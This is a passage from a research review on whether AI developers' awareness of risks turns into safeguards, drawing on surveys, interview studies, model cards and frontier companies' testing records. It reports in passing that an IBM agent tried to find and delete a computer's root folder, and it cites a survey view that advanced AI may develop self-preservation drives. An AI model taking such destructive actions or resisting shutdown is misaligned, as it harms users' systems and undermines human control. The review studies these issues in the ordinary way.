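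An earlier and larger survey found a weak link of the same kind. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, run in autumn 2019, of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 284 rated their familiarity with AI safety research from 0 to 4 and said how much priority it should get, from −2 (much less than today) to 2 (much more). Each extra point of familiarity went with 0.1 points more support, with a standard error of 0.049. This implies a gap of 0.4 points between the least and most familiar researchers, but the real gap could be close to zero or as large as 0.8. The link was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

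Familiarity was more clearly linked to support for pre-publication review, in which researchers whose work might do harm seriously discuss its ethical implications before deciding what to publish. In the survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should do this, and agreement rose significantly with familiarity. This fits the claim about awareness, although approving of a safeguard is easier than using one.

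Knowing the vocabulary of AI safety is also different from knowing that one's own system could cause a specific harm. A developer who can define instrumental convergence may not know that the shop's refund agent gives out customers' addresses. In Field's survey, most respondents did not know that term, but 51% agreed with the underlying idea that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI systems.

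### Why people who know more worry more

Learning about a risk may make people worry about it, as the claim about awareness requires. But people who already worry have more reason to read about AI safety. A person's job can also account for both the knowledge and the worry. Safety researchers, for example, learn the terms at work, and many probably chose that work because they were concerned.

About 9% of Field's respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A small group with such different views could produce much of a modest correlation between familiarity and views on risk, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

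Field also ran an experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of what education can do. Still, the result does not support Field's suggestion that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

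If knowledge of risks produces concern, a company could make its current developers more careful by training them. But if concern comes first, the training may mostly reach people who were already careful.

Differences between people who reply and people who don't can also bias these surveys. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten answered. Of those, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Suppose only half of the people invited agreed. If 85 of those 545 people replied and only 26 of the other 545 did, the survey would still report 77%. Zhang and colleagues got a 17% response rate and compared respondents with a sample of people who had not replied. The respondents were more likely to be academics and had weaker citation records. The comparison used public profiles, so it could not measure whether respondents also cared more about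 safety.

Neither survey mainly sampled the people who decide on safeguards. Only 16% of Field's respondents, fewer than 20 people, worked in industry, and 80% of respondents to the 2019 survey worked at least partly in academia.

### Risks in model cards and harms in the news

Developers also describe risks in documents they write for users. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models on the sharing website Hugging Face. Of the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024, only 14% had a section on risks, limitations, misuse or similar topics, down from 17% in 2022. About 85% of these sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had not filled in that part of the template. This means that about 2% of all cards named any risk.

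Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from those cards and sort them by type. They then compared these mentions with 967 risks that researchers had named in published frameworks and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which Feffer and colleagues also used in their class.

| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' list | Share of recorded incidents |
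|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the developers' other mentions concerned discrimination and toxic content (44%) or technical failures and limitations (37%). These two types also account for about half of the recorded incidents, so developers had good reason to focus on them. The largest gap between developers' mentions and recorded incidents is in malicious use, which Rao and colleagues call a blind spot. Most incidents of this type involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, such as deepfake videos used to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. Developers' mentions of relevant risks were sometimes too vague to be useful. One card for a video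 model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk without explaining who might be hurt or how.

The 4% is misuse's share of all the risks mentioned, so it does not measure how many developers had thought of misuse. A developer who lists 24 technical faults and one way to misuse the model is aware of misuse, even though it makes up only 4% of the list. About 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, often because people had adapted somebody else's model and kept its card. Rao and colleagues counted these duplicates in the comparison, so one widely copied card can outweigh hundreds of original ones. Some developers may also have known about misuse but left it out because they considered it the user's responsibility or did not want to advertise it.

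The incident figures have their own bias, because the database relies on media reports, and the media are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a model that misreads long documents. The shares also depend on how researchers sort the cases. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted 874 incidents from the same database by hand and allowed each to have several labels. They found malicious use in 27.7% and irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9%. Misuse is clearly common among reported incidents under either scheme.

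People mention misuse more often when asked what worries them. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers and put the frequency of malicious use at 10.6%. Most of the researchers were more concerned about everyday uses of AI than about extinction. The comparison with model cards is rough because a different group of people writes them, but it suggests that the 4% partly reflects what developers choose to write down.

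### From concern to practice

Gao and colleagues also interviewed 18 developers who build software on existing models, then surveyed 86 others through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents rated the importance of eight safety concerns from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and every average was between 4.21 and 4.56. They rated safety problems in the data used to adapt a model highest and irresponsible or unintended use lowest. Malicious use averaged 4.35, slightly above harmful or biased output at 4.24.

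Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of strong awareness. But the survey named the dangers for the respondents, who were unlikely to tell a researcher that leaking private data doesn't matter. The 18 interviewees had to think of concerns themselves, and 13 brought up harmful or biased output, while only five brought up malicious use. Like the unprompted students in the password experiments, developers may not think of misuse during their work, even if they recognise it as serious once somebody mentions it.

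The surveyed developers then rated their own practices from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). The table sorts the main practices by stage.

| Stage | Practice | Interviewees who mentioned it, out of 18 | Survey score, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and choice of model | Study safety information about the model | 5 | Not asked |
| Preparation and choice of model | Examine the content of datasets | 3 | Not asked |
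| Preparation and choice of model | Work out what is sensitive for the product's users | 3 | Not asked |
| Development | Ensure the quality of the data | 9 | 3.25 |
| Development | Follow security practices | 9 | 3.24 |
| Development | Keep refining the model and system | 11 | 3.04 |
| Testing | Test the model's safety | 14 | 3.07 |
| Testing | Build a dataset for safety tests | 10 | 3.01 |
| After release | Monitor inputs and outputs | 7 | Not asked |
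| After release | Collect users' feedback on safety | 9 | 2.86 |
| Throughout | Work with other teams and experts | 9 | 3.09 |
| Throughout | Keep clear documentation | 10 | 2.93 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that practice is often inadequate in the early stages, especially when developers choose a model. That choice matters because the product inherits the model's refusals and weaknesses. Their survey included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, so the early practices have no scores. The finding rests on how few of the 18 interviewees mentioned those practices in an hour-long interview.

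Eight interviewees said they relied on companies to follow good safety practice. A small team may have little choice, since it cannot retrain the model or inspect all the data behind it. It could read the model card, but very few cards include information about risk. Survey respondents named poor documentation and a lack of staff as their biggest difficulties, each with an average agreement of 4.26 out of 5. So when one developer doesn't write down a risk, many others may not learn of it.

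The later scores, at around 3 out of 4, do not look especially bad, and subtracting them from the importance scores would be meaningless because the two scales measure different things. Comparing dangers within the survey is more informative. Respondents rated misuse about as important as problems with the model's behaviour, but they scored testing for misuse at 2.94 and testing of the model's behaviour at 3.22, a statistically significant difference of moderate size. How important developers think a danger is therefore does not fully determine how much they test for it. They may be less motivated to prevent misuse because outsiders often bear the harm, or less able to prevent it because they cannot predict what a fraudster will try.

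A safeguard can also be poor despite a good score. One interviewee tested a model by checking whether its answers to some randomly chosen questions seemed safe. Another used automatic scoring and sent the low-scoring answers to people for review. Both could truthfully report that they test for safety. Company rules explain some of the variation. One interviewee's company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team elsewhere had only agreed verbally to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office.

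In the survey, 74% of respondents agreed that a lack of money and time made safety work harder, and 64% said the same of trade-offs between safety and performance. The trade-offs had the lowest average score of all the difficulties, at 3.72 out of 5. These results only weakly support the view that cost limits safeguards, because the questions did not cover commercial pressure from rivals, investors or launch dates. Respondents may also find it easier to blame missing staff and bad documentation than to admit that they put the product ahead of safety.

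Surveys of this kind suffer from social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, and nobody inspected the respondents' software to check their answers. In the password experiments, freelancers who were not asked for security protected passwords much less often than students had predicted they themselves would for a real employer. It is even easier to agree on what others should do than to overstate what one does oneself. GovAI's *New Survey* found a broad consensus among experts on many safety practices for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but this doesn't show that the companies follow them.

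### Speaking up at work

In a company, the person who notices a danger often has no power to add a safeguard and must persuade somebody who does. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and fire at targets on their own. Of the 225 who opposed such work, 69% said they would raise their concern with a superior, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and about 1% said they would do nothing. The respondents were predicting their behaviour in an extreme case and had nothing at stake when they answered.

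Movchan Agency surveyed AI workers about their past behaviour instead, and published the results on its own blog. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted by the industry, and 40% said they feared losing equity or the right to receive it later.

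The headline figure can't show that most safety concerns go unspoken. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the figure would include an engineer who heard an exaggerated sales claim and said nothing. It also counts anyone who had kept quiet even once. Someone who raises 98% of their concerns would have an 82% chance of having kept quiet at least once by their 85th concern.

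The sample matters even more, because nobody can apply the 82% to developers in general, let alone to staff at frontier companies, without knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and whom it counted as an AI worker. The figure could be too high if people with a grievance were keener to answer, or too low if some were ashamed to admit their silence. The reasons respondents gave are plausible, and the fear of losing equity would be a direct way for commercial interests to suppress a warning, but the survey is weak evidence of how often that happens.

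A survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, found a much lower percentage than Movchan Agency's survey. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports that three in ten employees felt unsafe telling their employer about harmful or unethical behaviour by AI tools because they feared retaliation. These employees used AI at work, but most had probably never built it. The two percentages don't contradict each other, because Writer asked people how they felt, whereas Movchan Agency asked what they had done.

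Research on other workplaces gives reason to expect that some developers will keep quiet about risks. UNLEASH (2026) cites work by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who found that employees with less power were more likely to stay silent, but spoke up more when their manager seemed open to hearing them. If that holds in AI companies, whether a developer's knowledge of a risk leads to a safeguard could depend on how open their manager seems.

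A survey of staff at frontier companies could provide better evidence. It is run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. In June 2026 AIWI was inviting staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to respond anonymously, and it promised to publish a report. Coventry University helped develop the questions, and its ethics board approved them. AIWI says it will not rank the companies, so respondents have less reason to flatter or punish their employer.

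Anonymity makes honest answers more likely but makes it harder to check who is answering. AIWI doesn't require anyone to name their employer, but plans to recruit through channels that give some assurance of where people work and to include trivial questions that only insiders could answer. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, which could put off the most cautious staff. Those who respond to a whistleblowers' organisation may also have more complaints than their colleagues. The survey asks both what stops people from raising concerns and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. Both matter because raising a concern adds no safeguard if managers ignore it.

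## Interview studies inside companies that build AI products

Interviewers can ask who made the decision after somebody raised a concern, what the safeguard would have cost, and why the team built it or left it out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which Deng and colleagues published in August 2026, reviews 161 studies of practitioners, most of them based on interviews. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their own work. In later studies, far more developers had, and companies had created specialist jobs and regular procedures for responsible AI work. Yet more than 120 of the studies report that building and releasing products takes priority over this work.

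Awareness probably did rise. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that responsible AI exists and matters, which is much vaguer than awareness of a specific harm. Safeguards increased too. For example, fairness testing went from something individuals improvised to an established procedure at many companies. But laws, free testing tools and specialist staff also spread in those years, so we can't tell from the review how much of this growth came from awareness.

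Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included anyone from Asia, where several studies found developers more enthusiastic about technical progress and less concerned about its ethics. The review puts the share of studies that included Americans at about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Few of the studies deal with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier companies. The findings therefore apply mainly to product teams and established technology companies.

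Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI products. Their employer is unlikely to have influenced their main finding, because it is unflattering to the industry, but there is more reason for caution about their account of growing professionalism. All nine had also published studies that qualified for the review, and they began their search with 45 papers they already knew.

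### What an interview can establish

Interviews can uncover safeguards that were never built, because someone may remember proposing them. Interviewees can also explain how a deadline or a missing budget stopped the proposal. When people at different companies describe the same steps, the mechanism probably exists.

Interviews are much worse at showing how often commercial pressure affects safeguards. The 120 papers include any that reported that responsible AI work lacked priority, however much or little the company left undone, so their number does not measure how many safeguards were lost. The main studies did not count the safeguards that teams proposed and dropped, or measure the harm that followed. Even a figure such as "nine of 35 developers mentioned time pressure" is hard to interpret, because the other 26 may have felt none or may not have thought of it during an hour's conversation.

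Many interviewees are specialists in responsible AI, who see one side of negotiations over safeguards. A specialist may believe a product manager rejected a safeguard to meet the launch date, when the manager thought it wouldn't work.

### Incentives and unclear responsibility

Employees who notice a danger may have no official time to deal with it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them volunteered to do responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

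The practitioners' employers mostly measured success by revenue, clicks or numbers of users. Preventing harm doesn't increase any of these, so employees who volunteered for this work had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers by doing it. Some practitioners made a financial case for the work, arguing that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards.

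Responsibility was also unclear. One interviewee said that new concerns are met with the question "Whose job is this?" A data scientist who volunteered said that senior people made the decisions and that it was hard to get ethical concerns through to them. If nobody is responsible for a harm, nobody gets blamed for leaving out the safeguard, whereas a manager usually has to answer for a late launch.

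Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the media. In several cases, however, employees volunteered to investigate possible bias in models being prepared for release, and the company set up a full-time team only afterwards.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop in which 13 groups discussed remedies. Several groups wanted people at many levels of a company, from employees to board members, to have a veto over an AI system that other interests could not override. The interviews suggest why: a company can easily ignore advice from people without authority. The workshop did not test whether a veto would work.

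### Launch dates, reorganisations and personal risk

Staff officially responsible for AI ethics still depended on other people's goodwill. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of such staff at technology companies. The researchers found that product teams were generally friendly, but that product managers controlled the time and money a safeguard needed, and company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. One woman who had left a large company recalled the usual answer: "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

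Late reviews made the conflict worse. Teams often consulted the ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it. At the design stage, a team can choose different data or decide not to use AI at all. Making the same change just before launch delays the release, so a safeguard that would have been easy to add during design may be much harder to add by then.

People who proposed safeguards also had to meet a high standard of proof. An intern at a company that depended on users' attention had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company went on favouring attention. Some teams also feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate, but an employee who had often heard this objection said he had not seen it happen.

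Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal contacts that staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had tried.

Anyone who objected to a launch took a personal risk. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and saw nothing that would protect him if he reported it. He said AI ethics staff often have to deliver bad news without being senior enough to stop the product. Promotions depended on launches and business metrics. Participants thought colleagues from marginalised groups felt the pressure most.

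Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Their sample may therefore leave out the most secretive companies, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. A few interviewees worked outside responsible AI. One, a director at a large company, said that he had never needed its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large companies about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company, though six people are too few to generalise from.

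### What reaches the product

Even an established team may find it easier to measure a harm than to reduce it. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023. Measuring whether a model works equally well for different groups rarely conflicts with a product team's goals, but changing the model may delay a launch or lower some other score, so staff had to negotiate changes. One company built a fairness measure into the system it used to compare versions of its products, but an interviewee said that getting people to act on the results was a separate problem.

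An applied scientist who joined a major product launch was told that the team had three months before release and, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. An outsider reading its records could have seen that specialists examined the product, but not that their findings could not affect the launch.

Product teams acted on a concern when a law covered it or soon might, when it affected quality for many users, or when a crisis made it urgent. Other concerns rarely got priority. For example, if the shop's refund agent gave out customers' addresses, the team would fix it because it may break privacy law. But if the agent were too suspicious of honest customers who write in poor English, it may go on mistreating them when they are few and no law or journalist pushes the team to fix it.

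Some companies did better because their leaders required reviews. Product teams there expected the review and had to consider possible harms in advance. Reviewers demanded essential changes before release and left changes that would take longer for later versions. Some responsible AI teams also built filters for harmful content that every product in the company could use.

The interviews took place while technology companies were laying off staff, and several participants lost their jobs before or after taking part. Participants said that product teams they had worked with might stop cooperating when money became tight and the pressure to release products grew. These interviews come closer than most to testing whether commercial pressure affects safeguards, because the pressure rose while the risks stayed familiar. But the layoffs also removed skilled people, so the companies became less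 able to build safeguards at the same time.

Some of the rejected safeguards were not good ones. Nearly half of the participants said they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions, and several accepted that those decisions belonged to product managers. One was frustrated that teams compromised ethics to move faster but agreed that a model also has to be useful and affordable.

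### Start-ups that have to survive

A start-up may run out of money before a safeguard brings any benefit. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder than large companies to support responsible AI work. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, people at small companies knew they should check their models for bias but had little time to do so while they were trying to keep the company in business.

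Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups. Many valued careful testing, but their investors and clients often couldn't judge it. One entrepreneur made sure to report an accuracy of at least 90%. If necessary, the company raised the figure without changing the product, by counting an answer as right when the correct option was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three.

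Another entrepreneur used varied data so that his model would work in more situations. This lowered its accuracy score, so it looked worse than the models of competitors that had used less realistic data. A client who compared only these scores would have chosen the less reliable product. The economic argument that markets reward safety assumes that customers can recognise it.

Some entrepreneurs resisted such pressure. Several avoided venture capital because they thought investors would push for fast growth or set deadlines that left no time for sound methods. Several raised money from the public instead, which let them keep more control, and one said the company had refused client requests it was not comfortable with. Winecoff and Watkins suggest that plentiful money for AI made resistance easier. A start-up with three months' cash left would find it harder. These accounts come from the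 entrepreneurs themselves, who had reason to present themselves as careful.

### Risks that IBM's agent developers noticed

The most detailed recent evidence concerns AI agents. For a June 2026 study, Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams and sorted their answers by awareness, motivation and ability.

The developers knew about many dangers directly tied to their products. Nineteen worried about inaccurate results, 16 about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 about leaks of company secrets or personal data. Ten thought an agent might damage the tools and data it was connected to, or expose them to attack. IBM's security staff had flagged one agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains every other folder on a computer.

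The interviewees had learned much of this without help. Nine said that agents were too new for IBM to have established guidance or experienced staff, and one had found "zero resources available". Eight said that hype made it hard to tell what agents could really do, and so which risks deserved attention.

The developers said less about harms beyond the product. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the public's main concerns about AI. The contrast is weaker for privacy, since 14 developers mentioned leaks, mostly from company files and customer records. The study recruited only people who had already worked on reducing the risks of agents, so other developers may notice even less.

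### Reasons to act and reasons to wait

Each developer ranked five risks to their product and explained the order. The interviews also revealed obstacles to safeguards. A developer can appear in several rows of the table.

| Reasons to give a risk priority | Developers, out of 35 | Reasons to postpone or avoid a safeguard | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would do its task badly | 14 | Engineering cost | 22 |
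| Users would lose trust or stop using it | 13 | The risk seemed to belong to somebody else | 15 |
| It could fail seriously after release | 12 | The agent would perform worse | 12 |
| It could break a law or regulation | 11 | Other business priorities | 10 |
| Clients or current business goals required action | 9 | Time pressure | 9 |

The biggest obstacle is the engineering work, which would exist even without competitors or launch deadlines. Guardrails make a complicated system more complicated, and somebody has to keep updating them as new attacks appear. Fewer developers mentioned business priorities and time pressure, which fit the definition of commercial pressure better. Engineering work and commercial pressure are hard to separate, though, because a company that wanted more safeguards could hire more engineers.

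Commercial interests seem to have influenced both how much the IBM teams did about harms and which harms they addressed. The developers prioritized failures that would hurt the product and postponed others. One developer put off work on the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust, saying it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

Developers also gave risks lower priority when they were confident in the underlying system. Fourteen judged risks partly by how robust they thought that system was. One worried less about an agent inventing commands because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". That developer knew of the risk but believed that others had already solved it. Developers did not always give a risk low priority when it lacked a remedy. Another gave leaks of company secrets a high priority because nobody fully understood how to prevent them.

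Many agents combine parts from several teams, which makes it easy to pass responsibility on. One team found a security weakness in a tool it depended on. Fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that owned the tool, so the first team had to work around it.

### Controls that made agents less useful

Companies want agents because they can work alone, use many tools and handle unexpected requests. Many of the developers' controls limited exactly these abilities.

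| Control | Developers who used it, out of 35 | Example | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps or answers | 15 | The agent follows a predefined workflow | It handles unusual requests less well |
| Checks on its actions | 14 | Another model compares its explanation with its plan | Time and computing power |
| Filters on data | 11 | The system hides sensitive details | A user may need the hidden detail |
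| Limits on access | 9 | The agent never combines a confidential sales database with web search | It can't answer some questions |
| Fewer or narrower tools | 8 | Each tool has one specific purpose | It can do fewer tasks |
| Human approval | 7 | The agent asks before it deletes anything | Someone has to be available |
| Easier goals | 5 | The agent works only on a limited problem | People must do the harder work |

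One developer replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own search queries. The agent could handle more kinds of requests, but its behaviour was harder to repeat. It now follows a predefined workflow.

Developers accept such limits because an agent is more likely to make a mistake in a longer task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake spoils the task, it will complete a four-step task correctly 81% of the time (0.95⁴) but a ten-step task only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Shortening the task, or having a person check the work halfway through, makes the result more reliable but leaves more for people to do.

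Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the control was itself a language model and as unpredictable as the agent it was checking. One described this as "introducing another point of failure". Another had used a disclaimer as a safeguard and called it "a crappy solution".

A checking model can also block actions it should allow. Suppose the shop's refund agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a checker blocks 90% of the fraudulent requests and 2% of the honest ones. It stops 90 frauds but also blocks 198 honest requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each fraud costs and how many wrongly refused customers leave. The shop needs good test data to measure those two rates, and ten of the IBM developers said they lacked adequate ways to assess their agents' risks.

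Some safeguards made the product better. One IT agent checked whether its repair had worked and tried again if it had not, which improved its results. Thirteen developers showed users what an agent had done or where its information came from, partly to help them trust it. Safety and usefulness therefore conflict most when controls restrict what an agent may do.

These results come from one company, which had an AI ethics board and governance software. Three IBM employees coded the interviews, although they discussed the analysis with outside colleagues. Lee and colleagues did not test the agents, so they cannot say how many attacks or errors the controls the developers described would stop.

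### Regulation, customers, reputation and cheaper tools

Regulation affects developers' awareness as well as their motivation. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers mainly raised concerns about privacy, largely because of privacy laws in Europe and California. European developers were also more aware of responsible AI than others and often attributed this to European law. Fear of fines may explain part of any link between awareness and safeguards, as with the start-ups that had dealt with European privacy law.

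Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often led companies to write policies, create jobs and fund internal reviews. Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues agreed that regulation would make leaders take ethics seriously, especially if it came with financial penalties. They also wanted clearer standards. Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness would ask whether the target was 80% or 85%, and the staff often had no legal standard to give them. But participants feared rules that treated every company alike, such as a requirement that all platforms collect data on their users' backgrounds.

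Expensive regulation can lead developers to abandon a product or look for a loophole. The entrepreneurs whom Winecoff and Watkins interviewed mostly welcomed privacy rules, which matched their own values, but they were much less happy with the FDA's approval process for medical AI. Partly because of its cost and difficulty, one company gave up AI products that an entrepreneur there thought could save lives. Others tried to operate where the rules were unclear. Yet one entrepreneur also saw a commercial benefit in FDA approval, because customers trusted it more than they trusted statistics.

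Customer demand can also win support for safeguards, and it works best when the customer bears the harm. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which companies put more effort into explaining their models' decisions after customers asked them to. At IBM, one developer prioritized preventing leaks of personal data because clients always worried about sharing details such as ID numbers.

Outsiders such as journalists have some influence because companies fear for their reputations. Practitioners told Rakova and colleagues that they would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. The question makes a distant harm feel like an immediate risk to the company, but it is less persuasive if the harm is unlikely to become public.

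Easy-to-use tools reduce the work of adding a safeguard without changing anyone's values. Participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues built fairness measures into systems that engineers already used, so that teams got the results without extra work. But such tools are also easy to misuse. In one study in the review, developers who considered sex a sensitive category removed it from their data. A model can often infer a person's sex from other information, so this does not reliably remove the bias. In another, developers applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. Both groups were aware of bias and acted on it, but their safeguards were weak.

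### Surface compliance

Appeals to profit may produce safeguards that are mostly for show. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when doing so suited the business. Practitioners in many studies said that arguments based on profit were more likely to lead to superficial compliance than to real change.

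The same can happen under regulation. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments and formal procedures. Courts came to accept these as evidence of good faith even when the employer's treatment of workers had not changed. Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy. An AI company could likewise complete an impact assessment for every product without changing any of the products.

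The objection is weaker when the company itself pays for the harm, as the shop does with refund fraud. A company that mainly wants to reassure journalists may need only a filter it can point to. Even a formality can be useful if it brings in an expert. Participants told Ali and colleagues that a checklist would not fix a product by itself but could alert expert reviewers, who could then question the team in more depth.

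Deng and colleagues want regulators to ask companies how they acted on the risks they identified and why they accepted particular trade-offs. Companies could still treat a written answer as a formality. To check it, a regulator would need test results from before and after the company changed the product, or access to the product itself.

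## Published policies and testing records of frontier companies

Frontier companies usually publish a system card with a new model, which reports their tests, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. They also publish their safety frameworks, and journalists have reported how long the tests took. These records help show what a company knew and promised, and when, but the companies write most of them and decide what to leave out.

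### Testing time at OpenAI

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its first big chance to apply its new procedure for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a bioweapon. Three people told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers squeezed the tests into one week.

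OpenAI's spokesperson said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A representative of the testing team said that a week was enough for the tests, but he also said, "Let's not do it again." The team had rehearsed for several weeks and had booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

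The single week covered only the tests for catastrophic harm. OpenAI says in its *GPT-4o System Card* that more than 100 outside testers probed versions of the model from early March to late June, so this work started well before the launch and ended after it.

The GPT-4o case is unusually direct evidence that commercial pressure can weaken a safeguard, because OpenAI's leaders set the launch date first and the tests had to fit the time available. It does not show that longer testing would have found a danger, and employees had expected the model to pass.

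OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future. Less than a year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people who said that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess new models. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), adds that the testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that testers used to get months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. This compares one long test with the shortest recent ones, so the typical cut may have been smaller.

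For models released in 2026, the published dates give only a rough minimum for testing time. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had confirmed this. OpenAI therefore spent at least two weeks assessing that one ability. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level, so it had more reason than usual to take its time. The dates also don't show how long testers had with the final version.

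### Faster tests or less testing

OpenAI answered the 2025 report by pointing to automated tools and to its tests of nearly finished models. Four days after the report came out, the company published a new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explained that OpenAI was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower studies, such as laboratory work or attacks by human experts, are meant to check the results. But if a model scores below the warning level on the automated tests, the internal Safety Advisory Group may decide that nothing more is needed.

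Automation can shorten testing without weakening it. If 20 people need five weeks to ask a model 10,000 questions and grade the answers, software might do the same work in an afternoon. Software helps less with finding attacks that nobody has thought of yet, or with testing whether a novice in a laboratory can follow the model's advice.

Anthropic (2026) describes this problem for biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but they can't show that it is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models become available before such studies finish. For this risk at least, quick tests became less informative as models improved, and automation alone can't justify a shorter assessment.

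Commercial pressure and automation probably both shortened OpenAI's testing. Their effects are hard to separate, because a company that releases models more often to keep up with its rivals also has a greater need for automated tests. For GPT-4o, the evidence points mainly to the launch date. The 2025 case is less clear. The Financial Times's sources said testing had become less thorough, which faster tools would not explain, but the sources were anonymous and the summaries of the report don't list the tests that OpenAI dropped. A list of the tests run on each model, with the hours spent on each, would make the two causes much easier to separate.

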